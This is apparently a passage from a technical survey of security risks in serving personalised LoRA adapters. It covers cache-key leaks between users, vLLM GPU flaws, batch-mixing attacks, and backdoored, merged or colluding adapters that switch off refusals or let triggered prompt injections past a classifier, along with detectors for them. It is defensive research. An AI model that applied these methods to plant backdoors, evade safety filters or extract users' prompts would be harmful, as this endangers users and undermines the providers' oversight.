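The wrong state does much less harm when the text in the cache doesn't determine the answer. This was clearest in tests where the researchers replaced the whole model with a new version under the same name. On school mathematics problems, the new version loaded the old version's state 96% of the time, but its accuracy fell only from 76% to 71%, a difference that could be chance. The cached part was a short question, and the model worked out the solution afresh. The loss was also smaller in larger models. When the two versions had opposite labelling rules, a model with 0.5 billion parameters lost 14.3 percentage points, while one with 32 billion lost 1.4 points, which could also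 be chance.

Cached state computed with weights of a different precision changed the wording of most answers but did not measurably reduce accuracy. On SGLang, cached state in the wrong number format reduced accuracy on reasoning questions to zero. vLLM's connectors are not exposed to that fault in the same way, because LMCache's key includes the number format.

All the adapters in these experiments were task adapters, and the researchers gave the most closely studied pair opposite aims so that errors would be visible. Two people's preference modules will usually differ less. If Ben received state made under Ana's adapter, his answers might be a little shorter or more formal than he likes, and he would have no reason to suspect a fault. No experiment has measured how much of one person's preferences would carry over into another person's answers.

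### How often the wrong state would arrive

The fault occurs only if the shared opening fills at least one of the fixed-size chunks in which the connector stores state (128 tokens in some of the tests), the worker does not have the opening in its own cache, and a request with a different configuration has reached the store first.

Song and colleagues estimated the range of error rates using workers that differed in precision and requests that opened with one of eight realistic system prompts. When the other kind of worker had already stored every opening, 167 of 200 requests received the wrong state. When each worker had time to fill its own cache first, only 3 of 200 did. In a test with four workers and 600 requests, the error rate was 10% if a load balancer spread requests evenly and close to zero if it consistently sent requests with the same opening to the same worker. The rate rose from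 3% with eight different openings to 16% with 128, because the local caches overflowed and the workers read from the store more often.

A newly started worker is the most exposed because its own cache is empty. In a simulated software update, a new worker received the old version's state for all 100 requests and answered 73% of them correctly. Blocking the wrong state raised this to 92%.

These rates come from constructed traffic because no available record of real requests includes the configuration that produced each piece of cached state. A service with thousands of personal adapters would presumably depend heavily on its store, because each adapter needs its own entries in the local caches.

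### A salt that never reaches the store

The connectors also drop the cache salt, which operators set to stop users from detecting each other's prompts through response times. Two users with different salts can't share state inside one vLLM server, but they can share it through the store.

Song and colleagues tested what an observer could learn from this. The observer had a list of possible prompts, did not know the other user's salt, and measured only the response times of requests sent to a different server from the other user's. Earlier timing attacks required the two to share a server. With up to ten candidates, the observer always identified the other user's prompt. With 100, the observer was right 93% of the time, compared with 1% for a random guess. The test doesn't show that anyone could reconstruct an unknown prompt, and saturating the store with other requests hid the signal.

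### Two rules for a safe cache key

Let x be the tokens of a prompt and c the configuration of a request, including its adapter, weights and salt. Song and colleagues propose two rules for any two configurations c₁ and c₂:

1. If KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂), then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂).
2. If c₁ and c₂ may not share state, then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂).

The first rule keeps answers correct. If Ana's and Ben's adapters produce different keys and values for the same text, the system must store them separately. The second rule protects privacy. If Ana and Ben both use the base model without adapters, their keys and values for the same text are identical, so the system can separate them only by a difference in permission, such as different salts.

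Adding a server's internal adapter number to the cache key isn't enough, because two workers may give the same adapter different numbers and then fail to share state that they should share. In vLLM, the scheduler looks for saved state before the model processes the prompt, and the worker saves state afterwards. The worker doesn't reliably have the adapter's identity or the salt. If only the scheduler used these values, it would search for keys that the worker never writes, and the store would become useless without any error message.

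The researchers' fix combines the adapter's identity, the salt, and the model's version, precision and number format into one description. A hash function shortens this description, and both parts of the server add the result to the key. The table shows how many tokens a test request loaded from the store, depending on what the key included.

| Added to the key | Same adapter and salt | Different adapter | Different salt |
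|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 656 | 640 | 672 |
| Adapter | 656 | 0 | 672 |
| Salt | 656 | 640 | 0 |
| Both | 656 | 0 | 0 |

A provider may retrain Ana's adapter as her preferences change, so it matters how the server identifies adapters. On SGLang, the fix computes a fingerprint of the adapter's contents, so a retrained adapter gets new cache keys automatically. For a 40-megabyte adapter, this takes about a second the first time and 0.06 seconds each time after that. On vLLM, the fix uses the adapter's name, so a provider would apparently have to change the name after every retraining, or the new adapter could receive cached state computed with the old one.

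The fix had no measurable effect on speed when the state was in the store. The average time to the first token changed by at most 0.34 milliseconds, while repeated runs of the same test differed by about 3 milliseconds. The main drawback is the extra storage. In the unsafe version, twelve prompt openings took up 214 megabytes, however many configurations used them. With the fix, each configuration needed its own 214 megabytes, so four needed 856. At that rate, a thousand personal adapters with the same twelve openings would need 214 gigabytes. In a test where the state no longer fitted in the store, the time to the first token rose from 24 to 65 milliseconds, and requests served per second fell from 42 to 15.

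SGLang 0.5.20 separates users with different salts and adapters with different names. In a test on 200 reviews, neither of two adapters with opposite labelling rules loaded any of the other's state, and accuracy stayed at 92%. But this release identifies an adapter by its name and file path, so when the researchers replaced the contents of an adapter file, the server gave the new adapter the old one's state for all 5,376 tokens of the test. The release also fails to distinguish versions, precisions and number formats. The fix closed all of these gaps in the researchers' tests. An older release, 0.5.8.post1, also ignored the salt.

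To find other omissions, Song and colleagues built a checker that keeps the text fixed and changes one setting at a time. It reports a fault if the keys and values change but the cache key doesn't. It tests only the settings on its list, so it can't rule out faults from other settings.

The experiments ran on single machines, not on a large service, and the vLLM tests used version 0.9.2. vLLM had reached version 0.27.0 by August 2026, so an operator can't tell from these results how a current installation behaves.

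### Sharing cached state on purpose

Separate copies of cached state use a lot of memory when many adapters read the same long text, so some designs deliberately share that state between adapters. They either ensure the shared state is exactly right or accept a small error.

Activated LoRA takes the first approach. The adapter stays off until a particular sequence of tokens appears in the prompt, and it affects only the tokens from there on:

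before activation: k = Wₖx
after activation: k = (Wₖ + Δₖ)x

The same holds for the values. Everything before the activation point is exactly what the base model would have computed, so the base model and every adapter of this kind can use it.

Li and colleagues built this into vLLM by changing when the adapter's identifier enters the cache key. For an ordinary adapter, the identifier is part of every block's key. For an activated adapter, vLLM adds it only to blocks computed after the activation point. If Ana has a long conversation with the base model and an adapter then checks the last answer for errors, the adapter can reuse the conversation's cached blocks up to the last full one. In the best case, a 16-token answer arrived 58 times faster than with an ordinary adapter, and the first token more than 100 times faster.

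The adapter can't change how the model reads the earlier text. It needs a higher rank than an ordinary LoRA adapter and performs slightly worse on some complex tasks. The design suits short, specialised steps such as detecting unsupported statements. An adapter for a preferred tone might need to act only on the later tokens, but the published work does not cover personal preferences. The design satisfies only the first of the two rules. Cached state that is correct for both Ana and Ben may still be private to Ana, so an operator would still need salts.

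*ForkKV* (Wang, Ren and Gui, 2026) takes the second approach. It relies on the fact that LoRA adds a separate term, proportional to BAx, to the base model's Wₖx. Wₖx is long and, at least in the first layer, the same for every adapter, whereas Ax is only as long as the adapter's rank. The server stores Wₖx once and a separate Ax for each adapter, and multiplies Ax by B when it needs the complete key. With keys of 1,024 numbers and a rank of 16, the shared part is 64 times as large as each individual part. For 16 adapters processing the same text of about 32,000 tokens, this reduces the memory needed from 64 gigabytes to about 5.

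From the second layer on, the method is an approximation, because the input x depends on what the adapter did in the layers below and Wₖx therefore differs slightly between users. Wang and colleagues found that the inputs remained very similar, with a cosine similarity above 99.4%, where 100% means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Accuracy on a test of calling software tools fell by 1.6%, compared with 21% when the adapters shared the complete keys and values without the individual part.

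ForkKV is designed for agents that work together on one job, where a slight influence between adapters does little harm. If the adapters were personal and Ana's request created the shared part, her adapter would have affected it from the second layer on, and Ben's answers could contain a faint trace of her preferences. The published tests measure answer quality and do not check for such traces.

A simpler method lets an adapter use the base model's cached state without any correction. Rajput (2026), in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, tested it with ordinary task adapters on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On 500 school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 49.8%. An adapter trained from a different random starting point lost only 0.8 points, which could be chance. Users may also lose some personalisation. On questions about an approximately 8,000-token text,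 the time to the first token fell from 486 to 30 milliseconds once the cache was ready. Because the reused state comes from the base model, no other user's adapter influences the answer.

### Two flaws in vLLM's GPU code

Even if every cache key is correct, requests still share a batch and GPU memory. In 2026, vLLM's developers fixed two errors that could expose one user's data to another through the shared batch or memory. Both occurred because an integer was too large for the variable that held it.

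| | CVE-2026-73558 | CVE-2026-53923 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 13 August 2026 | 22 June 2026 |
| What could leak | Part or all of another user's result from the same batch | Remains of earlier data in GPU memory |
| Affected versions of vLLM | All before 0.27.0 | From 0.5.5 until 0.23.1rc0 |
| Severity | 5.3 out of 10, medium | 5.3 out of 10, medium, though ratings differ |
| Fixed in | 0.27.0 | 0.23.1rc0 |

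The August flaw affects a routine that runs between two of the base model's matrix multiplications. The GPU finds the data for each row of the batch by multiplying the row's position by the length of a row. If the product is larger than the variable can hold, it wraps around to a small number, and the GPU reads the wrong row. A request could then receive a partial or complete copy of another user's result, according to the official record, MITRE's *vLLM* (2026).

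The routine belongs to the base model, so the flaw could affect users with or without adapters. If a result reflected Ana's preferences, those would leak with it. The record describes the attack as difficult because it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control, but the attacker doesn't need an account. It also contains a note from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that a proof of concept exists. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) lists affected versions back to 0.1.0 because nobody has specified when the error first appeared.

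The June flaw affects only models stored in GGUF, a file format for compressed weights. To use such a model, vLLM expands the weights into a newly reserved area of GPU memory. The flaw could make vLLM fill only part of that area and leave old data in the rest. On a server with several customers, the old data may come from other users' requests, according to the software company Red Hat in *CVE-2026-53923 vllm* (2026).

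The leftover numbers would sit where the model's weights should be, so an outsider would presumably see them only through their effect on the answers. That makes the harm hard to judge, and the ratings differ as a result. OSV's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) gives a score of 5.3, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-53923*, from Croatia's national cybersecurity team, lists 7.5, and Red Hat rates the flaw as low. None of the records for either flaw describes a real user's data leaking.

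### Models that mix users' rows

The GPU errors were mistakes in carrying out the model's calculations. In some models, the calculations themselves combine data from different users.

A *mixture-of-experts* model contains several alternative sub-networks, the experts, in each layer, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Under one system, called expert-choice routing, each expert picks the tokens it will process from the entire batch. If the batch contains T tokens and the layer has N experts, each expert accepts

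K = γT/N

tokens, where γ is the average number of experts per token. With 400 tokens, eight experts and γ = 1, each expert takes the 50 tokens that score highest for it. Ana's and Ben's tokens compete for those places, so Ana's prompt can affect how the model processes Ben's.

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) that this competition can reveal a prompt. An attacker whose text shared a batch with a secret message could tell from the model's output whether a guess about the message was right. In their test, the method fully recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words.

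The test was far from a real service. The researchers used only the first two layers of the model Mixtral and replaced its router with an expert-choice router. Their attacker had a copy of the model, controlled each text's position in the batch, and could have the secret message processed repeatedly. The guesses were limited to 26 letters and a space. The result shows that a design chosen for efficiency can break the separation between users, but it doesn't show that a commercial service was ever vulnerable. A router that never makes one user's tokens compete with another's would remove this channel.

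*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) examines models that someone has deliberately altered. A model file can describe the sequence of operations as well as the weights. By changing the operations before a provider installs the model, an attacker can make it copy data between rows of a batch, so that one user receives another's answer or controls what the other receives. The altered model otherwise works normally. The researchers think the greatest risk comes from third parties who convert models to other formats or publish their own versions on public sites. An attacker can't choose whose requests end up in the same batch, which makes it hard to target a particular person.

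Their defence is a program that examines the operations before anyone uses the model. It gives each user in an imaginary batch a number and tracks which users could have influenced each value. Recording every user separately would take too much memory, so the program keeps only the lowest and highest numbers. When an operation combines two values, their labels combine as

(a, b) ⋆ (c, d) = (min(a, c), max(b, d))

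Suppose Ana is user 1 and Ben is user 2. Combining two values from Ana's prompt gives (1, 1) ⋆ (1, 1) = (1, 1), which is safe. Combining one of her values with one of Ben's gives (1, 1) ⋆ (2, 2) = (1, 2), and the two different numbers show that the users' data has mixed. The model passes if every value in Ana's output is labeled (1, 1), every value in Ben's is labeled (2, 2), and so on for the other users.

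Küchler and colleagues applied the program to 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site where people publish models. It proved that 361 kept users apart and found leaks in 269. The leaks appeared to be accidental, and all came from dynamic quantization, which saves work by rounding the numbers inside the model to a small set of levels. It spaces these levels between the smallest and largest numbers in the whole batch. If all the numbers lie between −4 and 4, 256 levels are about 0.03 apart. If Ana's request contains values of −40 and 40, the levels are about 0.31 apart for everyone. Ben's numbers are then rounded ten times more coarsely, so he might get a slightly different answer because of Ana's request. The researchers note that such a leak could be difficult to exploit.

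The program reached neither verdict on the other 1,050 files. It needs the size of every table of numbers in advance and a rule for every operation in the model. A proof covers only the input sizes examined, so a provider has to check each size it uses. The program does not check whether the server carries out the operations correctly, so it would not have found the overflow behind CVE-2026-73558, where the model's design was sound but the GPU code read the wrong row.

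### Faults outside the model

The best-documented leak between real users came from a bug in a program for fetching cached account data, not from the language model. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, the reply to a cancelled request could remain in a shared connection and go to the next user whose request used that connection. Some people saw the titles of other users' chats, and the bug may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that the data belong to the user who requested them. A server that fetches preference modules in a similar way would need the same check.

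In September 2026 the security company Check Point reported a way to pass data between ChatGPT accounts. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, the isolated environments where the assistant runs code could all write and read notes in the same internal service for software packages. In a demonstration, a planted instruction made one account's assistant send email data to another account through this service. OpenAI has since closed the channel.

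## What can a malicious adapter do?

A malicious adapter can let a language model behave normally until a certain word or topic appears in the prompt, then make it insult the user, stop refusing dangerous requests or take a harmful action. Researchers have shown this many times with task adapters, which give a model a skill such as answering medical questions, but no published test appears to use adapters that hold one person's preferences. If a server applies an adapter only to requests from the adapter's owner, the owner bears most of the harm. Other people are at risk when a provider offers the adapter to many users, merges it into the base model or uses it to filter messages.

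### How a stranger's adapter reaches a user

Adapters can come from the provider or from the user's own history, but many people also download ones that strangers have published on hubs such as Hugging Face. *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025 Hugging Face had 796 LoRA adapters for a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and that a search for "LoRA" returned more than 36,000 results. A year later, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) put the number of adapters there at hundreds of thousands.

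Some of these adapters change a model's personality. People in role-playing communities use them to make a model talk like a particular fictional character, and share them on forums and in semi-private groups. This is the closest public equivalent to sharing a preference module. Trying an adapter takes little effort because serving programs such as vLLM, LoRA eXchange and ExLlamaV2 can switch adapters while the model is running.

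People usually get their base model from a well-known company with a reputation to lose, but most adapters come from individuals. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody certifies adapters and that users have few ways to check who contributed them. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon) found public adapters that did not match the version of the base model they were supposed to fit, and others that hardly changed the model at all. These faults could be accidental, but they suggest that few people check what they download.

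### Why normal test results prove little

A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, which can be a word, a phrase or a whole topic. An adapter can contain a backdoor because its effect can vary with the input. The matrix A reduces the input to a few numbers, and the larger one of them is, the more it affects the output. Suppose one of these numbers is 0.01 for ordinary text and 5 for text that contains the trigger. B then uses that number to add a change 500 times as large for text with the trigger as for ordinary text. Real backdoors involve many matrices and several numbers in each, but they also depend on the adapter responding strongly to a few inputs and weakly to the rest.

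Lelle's experiment shows that an ordinary test can miss a malicious adapter. The adapter sorted messages into harmless ones and prompt injections, so that a developer could use it to protect an assistant. Its base model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and its training data consisted of 546 genuine examples. With 25 false examples added, the adapter classified every injection that contained the trigger as harmless. Its accuracy on ordinary messages was 95.7%, the same as without the false examples. A developer who tested it in the usual way would have no reason to reject it, and anyone who knew the trigger could get an injection past it.

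The backdoor worked less reliably in smaller adapters. With the same number of false examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time on average at rank 8, compared with 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Accuracy on ordinary messages was about the same at all three ranks. The personal adapters that Profile-to-PEFT generates have rank 8, which is large enough to carry a backdoor. Five false examples had no effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, but with the 7-billion-parameter model the attack succeeded 58% of the time.

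Some behaviours are harder to implant with an adapter. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes an attempt to repeat an earlier attack in which an agent downloads malicious software when it sees a trigger. LoRA could not effectively implant this backdoor in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the researchers had to train all the weights instead. Lelle's adapter only had to change a one-word label, which may be easier to learn than a complete command.

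### One malicious adapter, many useful ones

The best-known study of shared adapters has appeared in two rather different versions. In the first, *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) put backdoors into a coding adapter and a mathematics adapter for Llama-2-7B. When asked about one company, the model with the backdoored mathematics adapter named a different company in 92.5% of its answers. That adapter scored 29.9% on a mathematics test, compared with 30.2% for the clean adapter.

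The researchers then removed one type of layer from the mathematics adapter. The backdoor's success rate fell to 35%, while the mathematics score rose slightly, to 30.5%. The backdoor and the mathematical skill therefore depended largely on different weights, which suggested that an attacker could make them separately and combine them afterwards.

The latest version, LoRATK, from November 2025, tests that idea at length. The attacker starts with a public base model, a useful adapter published by someone else, and examples of the unwanted behaviour. The attacker trains a malicious adapter once, merges it with the useful one without further training, and publishes the result. The attack works only if a user downloads the merged adapter and later mentions the trigger. Liu and colleagues assume, but did not test, that some users will do both. This is plausible if the adapter is popular and the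 trigger is a common word.

The experiments tested three kinds of backdoor. One made the model comply with harmful requests, one made it hostile, and one made it refuse to help. The useful adapters covered common sense, medical questions and programming. The table shows the results for one of the two merging methods the paper recommends. "Success" is the share of tests in which the trigger produced the unwanted behaviour, averaged over the backdoors.

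| Base model | Task | Score with the useful adapter | Score after merging | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Common sense | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical questions | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Programming | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Common sense | 86.2% | 85.7% | 72.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Medical questions | 60.0% | 57.5% | 99.4% |
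| Mistral-7B | Programming | 34.3% | 26.3% | 99.4% |

The merged adapter did its advertised job almost as well as the original for common sense and medicine. Llama scored only 70.4% on common sense without any adapter, so a user would still see a clear improvement. Programming scores fell more, by eight to ten percentage points. That could put off someone who compared several adapters, but a user who tried only this one might not notice. The two models' results can't be compared because the researchers used a different set of triggers for each.

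Merging can weaken a backdoor. With the simplest method, the backdoor's success rate on Llama's common sense tasks averaged only 55%. Training the useful adapter further on the malicious examples kept the backdoor almost intact but cut the common sense score to 41%, and few people would keep using an adapter that scored so low.

LoRATK matters in practice because an attacker can train one malicious adapter and merge it into many useful ones, each of which appeals to different people. If the attacker had to train a new backdoor for every skill or fictional character, they could reach only a few groups of users.

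A later study, *JailbreakLoRA*, deals with keeping several useful skills at once, which is harder because the attack and the skills tend to interfere with one another during training.

### Attacks on tools and on published adapters

*The Philosopher's Stone* (Dong, Xue and colleagues, NDSS 2025) describes two attacks on models that use tools. The attacks can, for example, make a model insert a command that downloads malicious software. Such a backdoor can do more damage than a false or hostile answer, because an agent may carry out the command before anyone reads it.

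According to Liu and colleagues, the first of these attacks needs the data for the useful task. Dong and colleagues had described the second as independent of the task, but Liu and colleagues examined the code and concluded that it needs some knowledge of the task. They also compared the second attack with their own method, LoRATK. On programming, the merged adapter from LoRATK scored higher with Llama (34.0% against 27.4%) and with a Qwen model of 14 billion parameters (53.1% against 38.1%), but lower with Mistral (26.3% against 30.1%). Backdoor success was at least 96% for both methods in all three cases. These figures come from a rival team, but they reported the cases where their own method did worse.

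Users can also discover a backdoor if it activates without its trigger. If an adapter insults people who never mentioned the trigger, they will complain or stop using it. Chen and colleagues focused on this problem in December 2025. Their attacker makes a malicious version of someone else's published adapter without access to its training data. The method protects the parts of the original that matter most for its normal task.

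The tests covered six public adapters, including a chatbot, a medical assistant and one that hides personal details in text. On four of the six, false alarms were 50% to 70% less frequent than with earlier methods, and the attack succeeded about as often. The attacker could also adjust the balance between secrecy and reliability after training. People would install the adapter that hides personal details to protect addresses and telephone numbers, but a backdoor could make it leave them visible.

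In all these studies, the researchers made the malicious adapters themselves. The results are therefore good evidence of what a published adapter can do, but they don't show how many adapters on public hubs contain a backdoor.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

Users often combine adapters, for example one for a writing style and one for mathematics. With two adapters, a server can simply add both changes to each matrix:

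W′ = W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂

In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) showed that two adapters can each pass a safety test and still make a language model unsafe when they are added together. With both adapters present, the model complies with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse, even without a trigger in the prompt.

Two adapters that look safe separately can together stop a model from refusing, because refusals don't weaken in proportion to the change in the model's weights. As a simplified example, suppose a model stops refusing once its weights have moved more than 1 unit in a certain direction. Two adapters that each move the weights 0.6 units look safe when tested alone, but together they move the weights 1.2 units, and the model stops refusing. Ding's measurements are consistent with this explanation. Each adapter alone somewhat raised the model's internal probability of harmful answers,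 but the model still refused as firmly as before. Refusal broke down only when both adapters were close to full strength.

The experiments used Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-2B, with one adapter for a Shakespearean writing style and one for school mathematics. With either adapter alone, the models remained about as safe as the base model. Qwen complied with none of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard set. With both adapters, it complied with 100% according to one automatic judge and 91.1% according to another. Llama complied with 98.2%. The rates were lower on a second set of requests, probably because the training had used examples from AdvBench.

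Each adapter also improved the model at the task it was advertised for, and the model's score on a general knowledge test changed little. When Ding combined either adapter with an unrelated coding adapter, the model still mostly refused, so the danger came from this particular pair, not from merging in general.

The attack works only if a user installs both adapters. An attacker could recommend them as a set, but the more adapters an attack needs, the less likely anyone is to install them all. Ding found little benefit in using more than three. But testing combinations is much harder for a hub than testing adapters one at a time, because 10,000 adapters form almost 50 million pairs.

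Earlier attacks on language models also split a backdoor between components, but according to Ding, these generally still needed a trigger in the user's prompt.

*LoRango* (2026) provides further evidence from image models, using pairs of adapters that change a picture's subject, style or material. When both adapters in a pair were active, the model produced the attacker's image instead of the requested one in 97.9% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 98.7% on its larger successor, SDXL. With only one of the two active, the rate was between 2.8% and 4.6%, and with adapters from different pairs it was 0.5%. The attack still worked at least 87% of the time when four unrelated adapters were also active, so a user's other adapters offer little protection.

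In *When LoRA Betrays* (February 2026), Lyu, Xu and colleagues attacked the same two image models with single malicious adapters, disguised as ones that draw a certain object or imitate an artistic style. When they simply trained an ordinary adapter on false examples, the attack succeeded only about 5% of the time. The trigger was too similar to phrases that users normally type for the adapter to tell them apart. Their improved method succeeded 99.8% of the time, with little loss in the quality of normal pictures.

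Lyu and colleagues also note that a popular adapter on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, can be downloaded hundreds of thousands or even millions of times. Both image studies are relevant to personalisation because people use these adapters to get pictures that suit their taste. But language models work differently, so the success rates don't apply to them.

### Who is harmed

| How the server uses the adapter | Whose results it can change |
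|---|---|
| Only for its owner's requests | The owner's |
| As a style or persona that users can select | Those of everyone who selects it |
| Merged into the base model | Those of everyone who uses that model |
| Chosen automatically for each question | Those of everyone whose question leads to it |
| As a filter or to select tools | Those of everyone who relies on its decisions |

Suppose Ana downloads a malicious adapter advertised as giving answers a warmer tone. The server applies the adapter's matrices only to Ana's rows of the batch, so the adapter can't change other users' answers unless a server fault mixes up users' data or cached state. Ana could receive hostile or dangerous answers. If her assistant can send messages or run commands, its actions could also affect other people.

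The risk grows when a provider offers the same adapter to everyone as a ready-made style. Kliukovkin's survey showed that a few popular adapters can receive most of a service's requests. A backdoor in a popular adapter would reach far more people than one in an adapter that only Ana uses.

Merging an adapter into the base model removes the separation between users, because every request to that model then passes through the altered weights. In Lelle's scenario, a developer downloads a stranger's adapter, merges it and deploys the result. The users of that service can't switch the adapter off and may not know it exists.

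Some systems automatically select an adapter to suit each question. In these systems, a malicious adapter could affect the answers given to people who did not ask for it. No published test appears to cover attacks on this selection step, so it is unclear how easily an attacker could get an adapter selected.

Adapters that make decisions can harm people who never receive text from them. For example, mistakes by Lelle's classifier expose the assistant it protects. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* that a moderation adapter can work correctly in tests with the original base model but approve prohibited content after the provider compresses that model to save memory.

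### Loading adapters while the server runs

How far a malicious adapter can spread also depends on who can add one. vLLM can load adapters at run time only if the operator turns on that feature, which its developers call risky in production. If any customer can load an adapter under a name that others use, one customer's mistake can affect all of them. It is safer if only the operator can add or replace shared adapters, and each customer can use only their own private adapters and those the operator has approved.

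A provider that runs a user's adapter does calculations with numbers that a stranger chose. But an ordinary LoRA file doesn't specify which operations the server carries out. The server's code determines how to use the adapter's matrices, A and B, and applies them to one user's rows at a time. The file can therefore do less than the altered model files that Küchler and colleagues studied, which could make a model copy data between users.

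The file format can create a separate danger. Older adapter files often use pickle, a Python format that can run commands as soon as a program opens the file. A malicious pickle file could therefore attack the server itself before the model produces any text. An attacker who gained control this way might reach the profiles, adapters and conversations of every user on the machine, including those who chose other adapters.

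The newer safetensors format avoids this problem because it stores only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. A provider that accepts uploads can require this format instead of pickle. This protects the server from hidden commands, but it doesn't protect users from a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of ordinary numbers that a safetensors file can store.

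## Can a provider detect a malicious adapter before using it?

A provider can detect many malicious adapters before using them, but only reliably if they resemble the ones it used to develop its detector. In published tests, detectors found nearly every backdoor of a familiar kind but did worse with unfamiliar attacks, other base models and other types of adapter. Researchers do not appear to have tested these detectors on adapters trained on one person's data.

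A provider can screen an adapter by running it on test inputs and looking for unwanted behaviour, or by examining its weights without running the model.

### Running the adapter on test inputs

Lelle, who had put a backdoor into a prompt-injection filter, also tried to detect such backdoors without knowing the trigger. The test puts each of 21 phrases in front of known injections and counts how often the adapter classifies the message as harmless. If the adapter has no backdoor, no phrase changes the count much. An adapter is suspicious if one phrase changes far more answers than the others, or if the phrases change many answers on average.

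This can work without the exact trigger because a backdoor often responds to similar phrases. Lelle tested this with different numbers of false examples in the training data. With 50 false examples, new phrases that shared one unusual term with the trigger set off the backdoor at least 90% of the time. Phrases with the same structure but a different term did so only 17% of the time, so the adapter had mainly learned to react to the term. Training on 20 false examples produced a weaker and narrower backdoor, which the exact trigger set off 53% of the time and similar phrases 26% of the time.

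Another base model, Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, reacted mainly to a common word in the trigger instead. In two of three adapters, a meaningless phrase that began with the same letters set off the backdoor at least 85% of the time. A tester therefore can't predict which part of a trigger will matter.

The attack needs little false data. On the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, 15 false examples (2.7% of the number of genuine ones) gave an average success rate of 31%, and 23 (4.2%) gave 92%. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 15 were enough for 96%. With only five, the attack's success rate on the larger model ranged from 3% to 58% across three runs.

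Lelle tried the test on 30 malicious and four honest adapters. It separated the malicious adapters from the honest ones without error when some of the phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the score used, with no false alarms. All the ones it missed had weak backdoors. But adapters with a second trigger did not react to unrelated phrases, and the score based on the most effective phrase then did not distinguish them from an honest adapter.

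The thresholds also worked on the other two base models, though each comparison included only one honest adapter. In the experiment with the second trigger, the honest adapter scored 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025, so it would have caused a false alarm.

A tester can also let the model write freely and search the text for traces of memorised false examples. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a Microsoft scanner based on this idea detected 36 of 41 poisoned models that gave a fixed response to their trigger, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. The method depends on the hidden behaviour leaving such traces, and in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), only one of 512 freely written texts had anything to do with the model's backdoor.

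Li and colleagues found that an adapter can also pass a check in one configuration and misbehave in another, so a provider should test each adapter in the configuration it plans to use.

### What singular values measure

An adapter's change to a matrix, ΔW, is a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input, v, and adds one pattern, u, to the output. The part's strength is σ, called a *singular value*. A rank-8 adapter has at most eight singular values above zero for each matrix.

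*Spectral entropy* measures how evenly the strength is spread. If pᵢ is the share of each singular value in their total, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With the natural logarithm, e raised to the power H gives the effective rank, which is roughly the number of parts that matter. Here are two rank-4 updates whose singular values both add up to 20:

| | Concentrated update | Even update |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 17, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
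| Shares | 0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 each |
| Spectral entropy | 0.59 | 1.39 |
| Effective rank | 1.8 | 4 |

A backdoor might produce a concentrated update because it is a simple rule (if the trigger appears, give this response) that has to override the model's normal answer. One strong part of the update may be enough for that, whereas a broad skill such as programming probably needs many. But a harmless adapter that teaches a simple rule, such as one that only makes answers shorter, might look concentrated too.

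### Detectors that learn from examples

In *PEFTGuard* (2024), Sun, Cong and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise malicious adapters directly from their weights. They built a collection of 13,300 benign and malicious adapters for seven base models, including Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen1.5. Each adapter classified film reviews or news, answered questions, or followed instructions. The triggers for the malicious adapters included rare words, inserted sentences, and changes in sentence structure or writing style.

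The detector was 98% to 100% accurate on the kind of attack it had trained on. When it had trained on one attack and was tested on another, its accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of 12 tests (guessing would give 50%). Training on three attacks and combining several networks raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, February 2026) describes a detector that uses far less information. It represents each adapter by 20 numbers, five for each of four matrices in a single layer. The five are the largest singular value, its share of the total, the spectral entropy, the overall size of the update, and a measure of how extreme the update's individual entries are. A simple classifier turns these numbers into a score.

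The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three base models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B). They trained each classifier on 400 benign and 100 malicious adapters, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. All three classified every test adapter correctly. However, the malicious test adapters used the same two types of trigger as those in training, and the researchers assumed the attacker didn't know about the detector.

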